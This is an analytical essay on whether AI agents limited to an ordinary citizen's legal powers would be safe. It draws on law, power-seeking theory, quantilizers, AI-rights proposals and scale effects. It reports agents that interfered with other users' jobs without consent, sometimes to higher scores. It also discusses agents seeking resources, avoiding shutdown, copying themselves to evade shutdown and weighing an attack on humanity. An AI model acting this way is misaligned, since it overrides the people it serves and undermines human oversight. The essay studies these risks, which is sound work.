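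The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing as the group grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

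In the group orders, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent placed it before reading the request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read everything, Opus 5 got 73% of them right, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the block. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference.

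The agents used only powers an ordinary person has, so the results support the claim that harmless requests can combine into a bad outcome for the group. They support Kulveit's wider argument less directly, because none of the settings matched individuals against a company. Paliskara and colleagues scored the main outcomes mechanically, but they used AI models to judge consent and did not check those judgements against human ones.

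The remedies took little effort, so personal agents do not seem bound to coordinate poorly. But most of the remedies needed somebody with authority over the shared resource, such as a clinic that sets booking rules or a platform that can block an order. Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents who meet by chance won't always have a team lead. A single agent for everyone might run a calendar well, but it would be a poor model for a whole society because whoever controlled it would control everyone's requests.

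### Companies with an individual's powers

American law already gives corporations the powers of an individual. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 3.02*, every corporation has "the same powers as an individual" to do whatever is necessary or convenient for its business, unless its founding document provides otherwise. Vermont General Assembly's *§ 3.02. General powers* is almost identical. Both follow section 3.02 of a model statute that dates from 1950, and according to the American Bar Association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020), 33 jurisdictions have adopted all or substantially all of that statute.

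The Massachusetts list of corporate powers includes suing, owning land, lending money, making contracts, giving to charity and holding shares in other companies. It also includes a few that no individual could have. A corporation may buy its own shares, and it has "perpetual duration", so its fortune never has to pass to heirs.

American corporations began with much narrower powers. In the early nineteenth century, state legislatures usually created them one at a time for a specific purpose, such as building a bridge or running a bank. From 1811, New York let some manufacturers incorporate without a special act, but limited their capital to $100,000 and their existence to 20 years. Courts could refuse to enforce a contract that went beyond a company's stated purpose. In 1891, for example, the Supreme Court refused to make the Pullman company pay rent on a 99-year lease of another sleeping-car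 company's entire business, because the other company's charter did not give it the power to grant such a lease.

States gradually dropped these limits, partly to attract companies and their fees. New Jersey began letting corporations own shares in other corporations in the late 1880s, which made it easy to bring a whole industry under one owner. By then, limits on purpose and capital did little to contain large companies, and lawmakers began to regulate size and its effects. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned monopolisation, and in 1911 the Supreme Court used it to break up Standard Oil. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907 and restricted mergers that would reduce competition in 1914. Since 1994, federal law has generally barred a bank from buying a bank in another state if the purchase would give it more than 10% of the country's deposits.

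An individual's powers were therefore enough to let some companies dominate whole industries. This supports the objection, but AI agents differ from companies in ways that make them look less dangerous in some respects and more dangerous in others. The corporate clause is meant to expand what companies can do and end arguments about their charters, while the citizen limit is meant to be a ceiling. A company also owns property and owes debts in its own name, but an AI agent owns nothing, so its purchases belong to its principal, who may already be subject to the rules on size. Both of these differences make agents look less dangerous.

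In one respect, a corporation run mostly by AI agents looks more dangerous than one run by people. Standard Oil needed thousands of people to run it. They had to sleep, and some of them testified or went to work for rivals. A corporation run mostly by agents would also have perpetual life and an individual's powers, but its workforce would not sleep, testify or leave for a rival.

### Guards with a citizen's powers

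Private security guards are a closer match for the citizen limit, because security companies advertise it. Sklansky (1999), in *The Private Police*, notes that firms eager to seem unthreatening often stress that their guards can search and arrest only as ordinary citizens can, but thinks it is a mistake to give this much weight.

Security guards are not always limited to the powers of an ordinary citizen. Some states and cities give certain guards police powers, and most states let shops briefly detain suspected thieves in circumstances where an ordinary citizen could not.

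When Sklansky wrote, a citizen's powers of arrest were surprisingly broad in most states. Police officers made the vast majority of arrests without a warrant, and when they had no warrant their powers were close to anyone else's. Officers and citizens could both generally arrest someone for a minor offence committed in front of them, or on good evidence of a serious crime. The difference was that if nobody had committed the serious crime, the citizen was liable for false arrest and the officer wasn't. Even then, a citizen who had acted reasonably would probably pay little in damages.

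In a 1982 survey of 188 security workers in two American counties, half of the guards working for contract firms and 84% of those working directly for businesses said they had used these powers to detain someone. Half of the 194 police officers in the same survey said they had personally come across guards exceeding their authority.

Much of a security guard's power comes from the client's ownership of the property. *The Paradox of Private Policing* (Joh, 2004) describes a Disney World security officer who saw a man pass a counterfeit $50 note. The officer and a colleague stopped the man and two companions, showed them a badge and took them to an office, where shop staff identified them through a one-way mirror. The men argued that the search had violated the Constitution. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1977 because Disney World was private property that visitors entered with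 the owner's consent, and its officers weren't part of the government.

Having only a citizen's powers helps private guards in one respect, because American constitutional rules on searches and questioning bind the state and not them. In a 1964 case about a segregated amusement park in Maryland, the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of five black protesters because the guard who arrested them had a deputy sheriff's badge and had acted for the state. He could have made the same arrest as a citizen without the badge, and the Court left open whether the Constitution would then have applied. Joh concludes that private police have many resources besides official powers, and that "disempowerment cannot be inferred" from the absence of those powers.

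Canadian researchers had reached a similar view earlier. In *Search and Seizure Powers of Private Security Personnel*, Stenning and Shearing (1979) reported that Canada had 36,720 private security workers in 1971, excluding those who worked for governments, and 39,724 police. The law still divided everyone into peace officers and private citizens, apparently assuming that the police did nearly all the policing. Stenning and Shearing thought the growth of private security called that framework into question. Their later article, *Private Security* (Shearing and Stenning, 1983), found that private security serves the victim, who is usually the client, and relies on the client's resources to punish people. An employer can dismiss a worker whom its guards suspect of theft, and a shopping centre can ban a teenager, without proving anything in court.

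The limit did restrain guards in some ways. They couldn't obtain search warrants or wiretap orders, or order bystanders to help them. Resisting a guard's arrest typically wasn't a crime in itself, whereas most states punished people for resisting even an unlawful arrest by the police. A guard who wanted someone imprisoned had to hand the person over to public officials. Stenning (2000), in *Powers and Accountability of Private Police*, argues that private police have substantial coercive power but are answerable in several ways, and that people tend to overrate how answerable the public police are.

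Legislators can also change what a citizen may do. In 2020 three white men in Georgia chased and killed Ahmaud Arbery, a black man who was out jogging, and claimed they were making a citizen's arrest. Georgia repealed its citizen's arrest law the next year but still let shops and licensed guards detain people. *Citizen's Arrest After Ahmaud Arbery* (Swearer, 2021) opposed repealing such laws and recommended clearer limits instead. After the Georgia repeal, AI agents limited to an ordinary citizen's powers would have lost powers that human guards kept.

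The comparison with agents fails in several ways. A guard can hit someone, while most AI agents have no body. A guard can also be sued or jailed, and is paid for every hour on duty, so a company that wants ten times as many guards has to pay roughly ten times as much. The role of property carries over best. An agent that manages access to a platform used by millions gets its power from what its principal owns, and it can exclude people with no more than an owner's rights, just as the shopping centre excludes the teenager.

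### Adding rules about size

A supporter of the citizen limit can accept nearly all of this and reply that it calls for more rules on top of the limit. When ordinary corporate powers produced Standard Oil, the United States passed antitrust laws and kept its ban on companies collecting taxes or judging lawsuits.

The East India Company shows why it is useful to ban powers that ordinary citizens lack. The British trading company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men. Standard Oil, by contrast, could ruin competitors but couldn't tax them, and it had to obey the courts when it lost. Rules that limit a company's size need judges and regulators who don't work for it. Restricting AI agents to the powers of ordinary citizens helps keep those jobs with humans, so the two kinds of rule support each other.

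Some existing laws also apply only above a certain size of holding, and rules like these would cover agents. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose it. In Britain, anyone who reaches 30% of a company subject to the takeover rules must normally offer to buy out everyone else. Both systems add together the holdings of people who act in concert, so it wouldn't matter whether one agent or a thousand did the buying. A town could need a similar rule for housing, which would count the property company's 2,500 homes as one holding however many agents had bought them.

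This is a good answer to the case of the property company and a fair one to the case of the guards, whose power also grows with what their clients own. But no version of the citizen limit forbids lobbying against rules on size, and companies that had grown large through their agents would have the motive and the money to weaken those rules before anyone applied them.

The reply is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which doesn't depend on any one actor becoming large. If a thousand firms with 50 employees each replaced 40 of them with agents, 40,000 jobs would disappear without any firm gaining market share, and no monopoly law or disclosure threshold would apply. A rule aimed at this would have to limit how much the economy as a whole relies on agents, and legislators have little practice writing such rules. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with measurement, such as tracking the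 fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

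## Whether a limit on legal powers restrains power-seeking

The property company's agents bought 2,500 homes because their owner wanted them to. An agent might also gather money, computers or allies without being told to, because these help with nearly any goal. An agent looking for a cancer drug can test more compounds with a bigger budget, and can't test any if someone switches it off. If this reasoning is right, giving an agent a harmless goal isn't enough to stop it from seeking power.

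The citizen limit would restrain a power-seeking agent only as far as the power it wants comes with a public office. Measuring power numerically is one way to judge how far that is.

### A number for power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) models the world as a Markov decision process, which is roughly a one-player board game. The world is in one of a finite number of states, the agent's action sets the chances of each next state, and a reward function R gives every state a score. The agent acts to maximise its total score, with later scores counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. V*(s) is the highest total it can get starting from state s.

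On this account, a state gives an agent power if it is a good place to start for many different goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over many reward functions, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the score of the starting state, which the agent did not bring about. The factor in front turns the total into an average score per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

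In the paper's main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Suppose every state's score is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept that one state's score, which averages 1/2. One state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, because from there the agent can either stay or move to a second state and stay there, and the higher of two random scores averages 2/3.

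Turner and colleagues then proved that most reward functions make it better to keep options open, provided the world has a certain symmetry, as when the right-hand room contains everything the left-hand room does plus an extra option. If a reward function makes the left-hand room better, swapping the scores of the matching states makes the right-hand room better. So among all the ways of rearranging a set of scores, at least as many favour the right-hand room as the left. A similar argument shows that most reward functions make it better to avoid shutdown, if the agent maximises only its long-run average score. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it better to avoid the ghosts, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

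Turner and colleagues' proof covers only agents that act optimally in a finite environment. They conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at other people's expense. Their measure of power also depends on which goals are included in the average, a caveat that the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats. For example, if the only goal included is to be switched off, shutdown counts as the most powerful state.

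### What later critics accept

An agent can want some power without wanting it enough to take over. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money is useful for most people's goals, yet few of them would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would want power so much that they would find it acceptable to disempower humanity to get it. The theorem shows only that an agent, including one that wants to save the whales, does better with its options open.

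Thorstad also objects to predicting where an agent will go by counting states. He imagines a designer replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. A clever agent would presumably see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. If so, we can't infer much about whether an agent will enter a region from the number of states in it.

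Rearranging an agent's values also reveals little about the agent. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers is mathematically possible, but upbringing makes the first arrangement far more likely, and training may do the same for AI systems.

These objections seem right if the theorem is read as a forecast. Thorstad is less convincing when citing a conversation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, declined to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do with tools and a deadline, and incidents with working agents are better evidence.

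*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea without relying on discounted scores. In this version, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first also lets the agent do better whatever it wants, an agent with practically any goal would prefer it, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

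Public office usually adds a few lotteries to an agent's options. The power to issue parking fines helps an agent whose goal involves parking or revenue, but does little for one whose goal is to prove theorems. Money comes much closer to helping with every goal, and Tarsney gives it as an example, along with energy and computing power. Any adult may lawfully acquire all three. The citizen limit therefore still lets an agent acquire resources that help with nearly all goals, while withholding powers that help with some.

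Tarsney also finds that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, because each one opens some possibilities and closes others. In those cases, knowing that an agent likes power doesn't help to predict what it will choose. Prediction becomes easier when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This finding is the strongest support for the citizen limit in this research, because it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully get that much power without controlling courts, police and armies.

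### Ten outcomes cut to eight

Suppose an agent can bring about and maintain any one of ten outcomes. Two require holding public office, and the other eight require only what any adult may lawfully do. Each outcome's value to the agent is drawn at random from between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the most valuable.

With k outcomes, the chance that all of them are worth less than x is xᵏ. The average value of the best outcome is the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1). This equals the starting state's POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, if each outcome is one step away and the agent can stay there.

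| Outcomes the agent can choose from | Average value of the best one | Gain over having only one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.389 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.409 |

The citizen limit cuts the agent's possible outcomes from ten to eight, which lowers the average from 0.909 to 0.889. But keeping eight outcomes open instead of one still raises the average from 0.5 to 0.889. Removing a fifth of the outcomes therefore removes only about a twentieth of the incentive to keep options open. To halve that incentive, a rule would have to leave the agent only two or three outcomes. In four cases out of five, the limit doesn't change what the agent gets, because its favourite outcome is among the remaining eight.

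The result depends on treating the ten outcomes as interchangeable, and Thorstad's complaint about counting applies here too. Splitting "buy shares" into fifty kinds of share would make public office look negligible without changing anything about the world. The toy case also assumes that the values are independent, that the agent knows them before it chooses, and that losing one outcome doesn't affect the rest.

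Command of force breaks several of these assumptions. It might be worth far more than anything else. If the values of the two public outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 10, while those of the other eight stay between 0 and 1, the agent's best outcome is worth about 6.67 on average. Removing the two public outcomes cuts that to 0.889, a loss of 87%.

Force can also determine whether an agent keeps its other options. Suppose an agent that controls the police is safe from shutdown, while one that doesn't has an even chance of being shut down. Shutdown leaves it with a single outcome, worth 0.5 on average. Without the police, its prospects are worth 0.694, halfway between 0.889 if it stays on and 0.5 if it is shut down. The limit now lowers the value of the agent's prospects by 0.215, about ten times as much as before.

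This supports the limit, since people can stop an agent only while they control the means of stopping it. But it also gives the agent more reason to break the limit. Suppose an attempt to take a public power either succeeds, which secures all ten outcomes, or fails and gets the agent shut down. An agent that had to decide before it knew the values would try only if the chance of failure was below about 5% in the original case, or about 52% in the police case.

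### What people usually do

The citizen limit is based on what a person could lawfully do, most of which people rarely do. Any adult may lawfully try to buy up a seaside town, for example, but hardly anybody does. A designer might instead base the limit on what people usually do.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design of this kind called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of the things people might do in its situation. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with actions more common among people still more likely to be picked. If q is 1, it imitates people,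 and as q gets closer to 0, it behaves more like an agent that always takes the best option.

Since the quantilizer keeps a fraction q of what people do, no act can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the human level, even if the designer doesn't know which acts are harmful.

Suppose one resident in 10,000 would fight a planning application by sending the council forty thousand letters, and that this works better than any other response. An agent that always takes the best option sends the letters, and the default reading of the citizen limit allows this. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the most effective 1% of residents' responses. It sends the letters one time in a hundred, which is 100 times as often as a resident would but still rare.

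The protection weakens when the agent makes several choices. Suppose one person in 1,000 would buy the only lane to a certain farm, and one in 1,000 would buy the farm's mortgage. Either purchase alone is harmless, but someone who makes both can force the farmer out. If people make these choices independently, one in a million makes both. A quantilizer that makes each choice separately with q at 0.01 might make each purchase one time in ten, and both one time in a hundred. That is 10,000 times the human rate, the square of 100. If the harms of separate acts add up, the factor stays at 100, but plans for gaining power often depend on combinations. After ten such choices, the bound on a combination is 100 multiplied by itself ten times, which is too large to be reassuring. The designer could keep the factor at 100 by having the agent rank whole plans and choose once, but would then need a distribution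 of whole human plans.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares the method to taking an apple at random from a heap with one rotten apple. It also raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. One answer, suggested in the online post *Explained simply quantilizers*, is a language model trained to predict human text but not trained further to pursue rewards. The designer could draw 100 plans from it and use the best. According to the post, the resulting agent would probably perform too poorly to be useful.

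*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on three computer games, using between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people playing each. The agents were deliberately given goals that were a little wrong. In one game, the designer wanted a simulated leg to hop forward, but the agent's score depended on how far it leaned forward, and an ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than ordinary learning agents in all three games. One quantilizer, with q at 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the hopping game, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

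Carey also showed that the mathematical guarantee is useful only if there is a limit on how far the agent's score can understate an act's real value, and if the human examples show whatever the score leaves out. A Google DeepMind safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), expresses doubt that weakening an agent's optimisation is worthwhile, because it makes the agent worse at everything, including the harmless parts of its job. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

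A quantilizer also copies common wrongdoing. If 2% of people would lie on an insurance form, and lying gets the best payout, the top 1% of responses are all lies, so an agent that picks from them always lies. The citizen limit forbids this, and developers could combine the two by removing every unlawful act from the human distribution before the agent ranks the rest. If one person in a million would lawfully set out to buy a town, an agent with q at 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000. This would restrain lawful power-seeking much better than the citizen limit alone, but it would also give up much of the benefit of a capable agent.

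### Property and contracts for the AI itself

Under the rules described so far, an AI agent signs contracts and buys things only for other people. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that leaving AI systems with nothing of their own makes violent conflict more likely. They would let advanced systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs in their own name. The Institute for Law & AI notes in a summary that the law already extends such rights to corporations and nation-states.

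Their argument concerns future systems that can pursue long plans about as well as people can. They assume that such a system has goals that conflict with human goals, and that it can predict what people will do and plan around it. They also assume that it is powerful enough that it might either win or lose a fight with humanity. People can switch off a weaker system, and a much stronger one might need nothing from us. They model all humans as one player and all AIs as another, much as theorists of war treat a country as one player.

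Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. An owner whose AI shares 40% of their goals would do better to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can predict this, so it has reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein think the result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

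Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Attacking therefore gets a side 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both attack, and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down would be hard to believe, since people might break it as soon as AI systems became more dangerous. Such a promise also gives the AI only what it takes from its owner. A forum summary of the article, *Beyond control the strategic case for AI rights*, adds that a slight shift in the balance of power could end a peace based on such a promise.

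A treaty between humans and AIs would fail too, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein put their hope in small deals that courts can enforce. For example, people might give an AI some computing power to use as it likes in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each deal leaves both sides a little better off, and either side would lose all future deals if it destroyed the other.

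Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year of trade is worth 3 and an attack brings 5 but ends trade for good. If both sides expect ten more years of trade, peace is worth 30 and attacking is worth 5. If the AI expects people to have nothing left to sell after this year, peace is worth only 3, so it attacks. Even with ten years of trade ahead, a side that is sure the other is about to attack does better by attacking, so peace also requires each side to trust that the other wants it.

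Much therefore depends on how long people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and could do an hour of a clerk's filing in six minutes. Those six minutes would cost it $100 in earnings from drug design, so it gains by paying the clerk $20 to do the filing. The argument is sound while computing power is scarce. If the AI can spend $2 to run another copy of itself for six minutes, it has no reason to pay the clerk $20.

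Treating each side as one player is also a strong assumption. An AI that trades with one company may still fear a government or a rival company that wants to delete it. Salib and Goldstein reply that copies of the first such AI might share the same goals and act as one. That could be true, but billions of humans do neither. The article also points out that countries that trade heavily are less likely to fight each other, but Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners.

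The powers in this proposal are close to those the citizen limit allows. AI systems could own things, make contracts and sue, as an ordinary person can, and Salib and Goldstein think political rights for them are probably unnecessary. They disagree with the principal limit more than with the citizen limit, because their AI would have no principal. If an AI bought 2,500 homes, it would own them itself, and it would never die and leave them to heirs. They accept that an AI might use its new rights to gain power, but think this is less likely than it sounds. They also argue that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud, violence and gathering too much power.

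That last argument identifies a weakness in the citizen limit, which restricts what an agent may do and gives it no reason to comply. But giving property to a system with conflicting goals risks a lot on a two-player model, and a government could find it hard to take the property back. It would be more sensible to start with systems that people could still overpower if the plan failed, though a peace agreement is least needed with those systems.

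### Rules an agent can ignore

The citizen limit is more useful against some kinds of power-seeking than others, partly because some powers work only if other people recognise them.

| What the agent tries to do | Does the citizen limit forbid it? | What happens if the agent tries? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tax assessments | Yes | It works only if the tax office's computers accept them |
| Order the police to seize a rival's servers | Yes | It works only if officers believe the order is genuine |
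| Buy land, shares and computers for its user | No | It works if the sellers agree |
| Draft every decision that a busy official signs | No | It works as long as the official keeps signing |
| Steal money from a bank | Yes, as existing law does | It works if the bank's security is weak |

The limit requires that someone has asked for each act, but an agent given an instruction as vague as "make $1 million" has a good excuse to buy almost anything that might rise in value.

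In the first two rows, the law makes the agent's act void, as it would a search warrant typed up at home. This is an advantage of drawing the line at public office, because an agent needs many people or computers to go along with a false claim to official power. But someone still has to check the claim. If a police force's computer passes on any order that arrives in the right format, an officer may break down a door before anyone asks who sent it.

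Theft doesn't depend on anyone recognizing an agent's legal powers, so limiting those powers adds nothing to the law against stealing. The same is true when an agent copies itself onto somebody else's server to avoid shutdown. Prison doesn't deter an agent, so unless its designers have made it care about the law or about its owner's losses, it has no reason to treat a rule against either act as more than information about what people will try to stop.

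In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent's behaviour depends on which states its actions can reach and how much it values them. The model has no term for legality. A law can change which states the agent can reach by getting a bank to close an account or a tax office to refuse a password. It can change how much the agent values those states if developers train agents to dislike breaking the law, or if the agent has property that a court can take. A citizen limit that exists only in a statute changes neither, so an agent willing to break it would make the same choices as before.

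## How number and speed change what an ordinary act does

The agent that asked 600 plumbers for a quote took up 200 hours of their time in total. It still kept to the citizen limit, because by default the limit is read as applying to each message separately.

One man whose agent requests quotes for a dripping tap wastes some of the plumbers' time. But if every homeowner in the city had such an agent, plumbers who used to receive three requests a week would receive hundreds, nearly all from people who would hire somebody else. The plumbers would probably stop giving the free quotes he relied on.

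### More of the same, or something new

In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2026) distinguish two ways that scale matters. When "scale is more," the same kinds of effect grow as people do more of something, though not always in proportion. When "scale is different," new kinds of effect appear beyond some amount. McKenna and Hartzog think lawmakers and judges tend to notice only the first, and so look for the wrong harm or choose the wrong remedy.

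Doing something more often can make it negligent to skip a precaution, even if each act does no more harm than before. American courts often judge negligence by the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose one letter in a thousand contains an error that costs the recipient $50. Someone who sends 20 letters a year causes about $1 of expected harm, so under the formula they needn't buy a $2,000 checking system. Someone whose agent sends 100,000 letters a year causes $5,000 of expected harm and would be negligent under the formula if they didn't buy one.

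A large number of acts also makes rare mistakes practically certain. An agent that goes wrong once in a million acts would average a mistake every 12 days if it acted once a second.

McKenna and Hartzog list four ways in which scale can bring new effects, and they accept that the four overlap and that there may be others. One is that scale can affect a different population. They draw on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that technology companies collect data mainly to learn about groups, and can then use what they learn on people whose data they never collected. Suppose a letting company's agent negotiates rent with 5,000 tenants and finds that those who answer messages after midnight rarely refuse an increase. It can then ask for a higher rent from a night nurse who has never dealt with the company. A human letting agent with 40 tenancies would be unlikely to spot the pattern,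 and the consent of the 5,000 tenants does not protect the nurse.

Large numbers can also create new problems. A few delivery robots are a nuisance, but enough of them could make a neighbourhood unpleasant to walk in. McKenna and Hartzog also cite an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman about arbitrary decisions. An employer who rejects applicants for an arbitrary reason does limited harm, because the next employer probably won't share it. If every employer in a field uses the same hiring agent, an applicant it marks down for an arbitrary reason can't work in that field.

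One agent's actions can also trigger reactions from others. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional fault at a big internet provider in July 2028. Its customers' agents rent servers from other firms, whose own agents mistake the surge in demand for a cyberattack and lock new customers out. Companies switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and the power utilities' agents impose blackouts. Every agent does the job its owner gave it. An expert could dispute any step in this scenario, but smaller chain reactions have already happened in financial markets.

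People leave a lot of information in public view because they assume nobody will go to the trouble of collecting it, and scale can make that assumption wrong. An agent can copy many web pages that a person with a notebook would be allowed to copy but never would. McKenna and Hartzog give the example of hiQ, a company whose bots collected LinkedIn profiles and whose software worked out which employees might be about to leave. A colleague who glances at your profile does no harm, but if your employer's agent checks 4,000 profiles every hour and reports who has just updated theirs, it becomes hard to look for another job discreetly.

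Any rule that judges acts separately is awkward to apply to viewing profiles, because whether one view is harmless depends partly on how many others go with it.

Finally, legal remedies can stop working. Suppose a shop's agent gives 50,000 customers a slightly misleading price that costs each of them $3. Hardly anyone would sue over $3, and McKenna and Hartzog point out that even a class action by the customers would leave out others who were harmed, such as honest rivals who lost sales. They suggest an injunction may sometimes suit such cases better, since a court order to change the agent would protect every future customer.

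Existing law can even favour someone who does a little harm to many people. American courts generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, partly because the number of claimants could be unlimited. The plumbers lost only working time, so this rule would apply to them even if they could prove the man was careless.

The distinction between "more" and "different" helps identify harms that a count of individual losses would miss. It doesn't provide a threshold, so a designer can't use it to determine how many plumbers an agent may contact. McKenna and Hartzog admit that people often can't tell how scale will matter until it does, and they recommend caution and regular review of the rules.

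### What the law counts

Whenever a lawful act became harmful in bulk, legislators and courts had to set a numerical threshold or find something else to regulate. The table gives four American examples.

| What an ordinary person may do | What the rule restricts | What the rule targets |
|---|---|---|
| Phone a stranger | Calling a mobile phone with an artificial or recorded voice without consent | The method, with damages for each call |
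| Buy a concert ticket | Getting round a seller's purchase limit or online queue | Tickets per buyer, and the method of exceeding the limit |
| Deposit cash | Splitting deposits so that the bank won't report them | Cash per person per day (over $10,000), and the reason for splitting it |
| Notice where somebody is in public | Police collecting a long record of a phone's movements without a warrant | Days of location records (seven or more) |

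The single act in every row is open to anyone, so these rules regulate totals, methods or intent instead.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 allows damages of $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law deliberately. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. If the man's agent had phoned 600 plumbers' mobiles in a synthetic voice, he could owe $300,000, unless the plumbers had consented, which they may have done by advertising their numbers. He would owe nothing if he had made all 600 calls himself. Limiting agents to an ordinary citizen's powers wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the request is the same and any adult may make it.

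Other telephone rules depend on the number of calls. Under a federal rule that took effect in 2021, a debt collector who calls someone more than seven times in seven days about a debt is presumed to be harassing them. The rule applies whether the collector dials by hand or uses a machine.

A rule that restricts a method can miss some systems if it defines the technology too narrowly. In 2021 the US Supreme Court read the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's definition of an automatic dialler to cover only equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A system that calls from a stored list of customers can therefore fall outside that part of the law, however many people it calls.

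The rule on tickets comes from the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, which makes it illegal to get around the controls that enforce a limit set by the seller. The ban doesn't mention software, so a person who evaded those controls by hand would seem to break it too. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused a group of ticket brokers of using 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets for one Taylor Swift concert where the limit was six, an average of fewer than six per account. Such a limit works only if someone can connect the accounts to one buyer. Any limit that applies to each agent separately has the same problem.

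American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. A shop that takes in $9,000 a day may deposit it daily, but since 1986 it has been a crime to split a larger sum to avoid the report, even if the money was earned honestly. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who had paid a casino debt with cashier's cheques of less than $10,000 each from several banks. The government hadn't proved that he knew the splitting was illegal. Within the year, Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge, though prosecutors must still show that the person meant to avoid the report.

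An agent might split deposits without any aim of avoiding reports. Suppose one schedules a retailer's cash collections, finds that deposits under $10,000 clear faster, and starts splitting larger ones. The owner never thought about reports, and a court may not accept that software has purposes. A rule about intent would leave a gap here, but a bank that adds up the day's deposits would still catch the total.

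*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) comes closest to rejecting the reasoning behind the citizen limit. In 1983 the Supreme Court had held that a driver on public roads can't expect his movements to be private, because anyone could have watched him. On that view, the police were only doing what any citizen might. In Timothy Carpenter's case, phone company records placed his phone at 12,898 points over 127 days. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of such records is a search, which generally requires a warrant. The majority reasoned that following somebody for months used to be so difficult and expensive that people could reasonably expect the police not to do it.

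The Court did not decide whether a shorter record would also count. Phone records aren't open to the public the way a street is, so the case isn't purely about adding up ordinary acts. The ruling also restricts only the government, so it doesn't cover an agent that buys location data for a private company.

A supporter of the citizen limit can accept all this and add rules about bulk conduct, like the takeover rules, but the limit can't replace those rules. For agents, the useful total to count seems to be everything done for one principal, across all accounts and copies.

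### Stopping an agent in time

Speed causes a separate problem because it can leave people no time to object. Forty thousand letters to a council over ten years come to 11 a day, and after the first week the council could ask the sender to stop. If an agent sends them all in one night, they arrive before anybody has read one.

Correction works only if it arrives before the next harmful act, as it often does for people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a feedback loop in which a person acts, bears the consequences and behaves differently next time. A parent can correct a child, and directors and staff can correct a company, because they work at about the same speed as the people they supervise. With an AI agent, a human bears the penalty some time later, when the agent may already have acted many thousands of times, and there is no evidence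 that the penalty changes what the agent does next.

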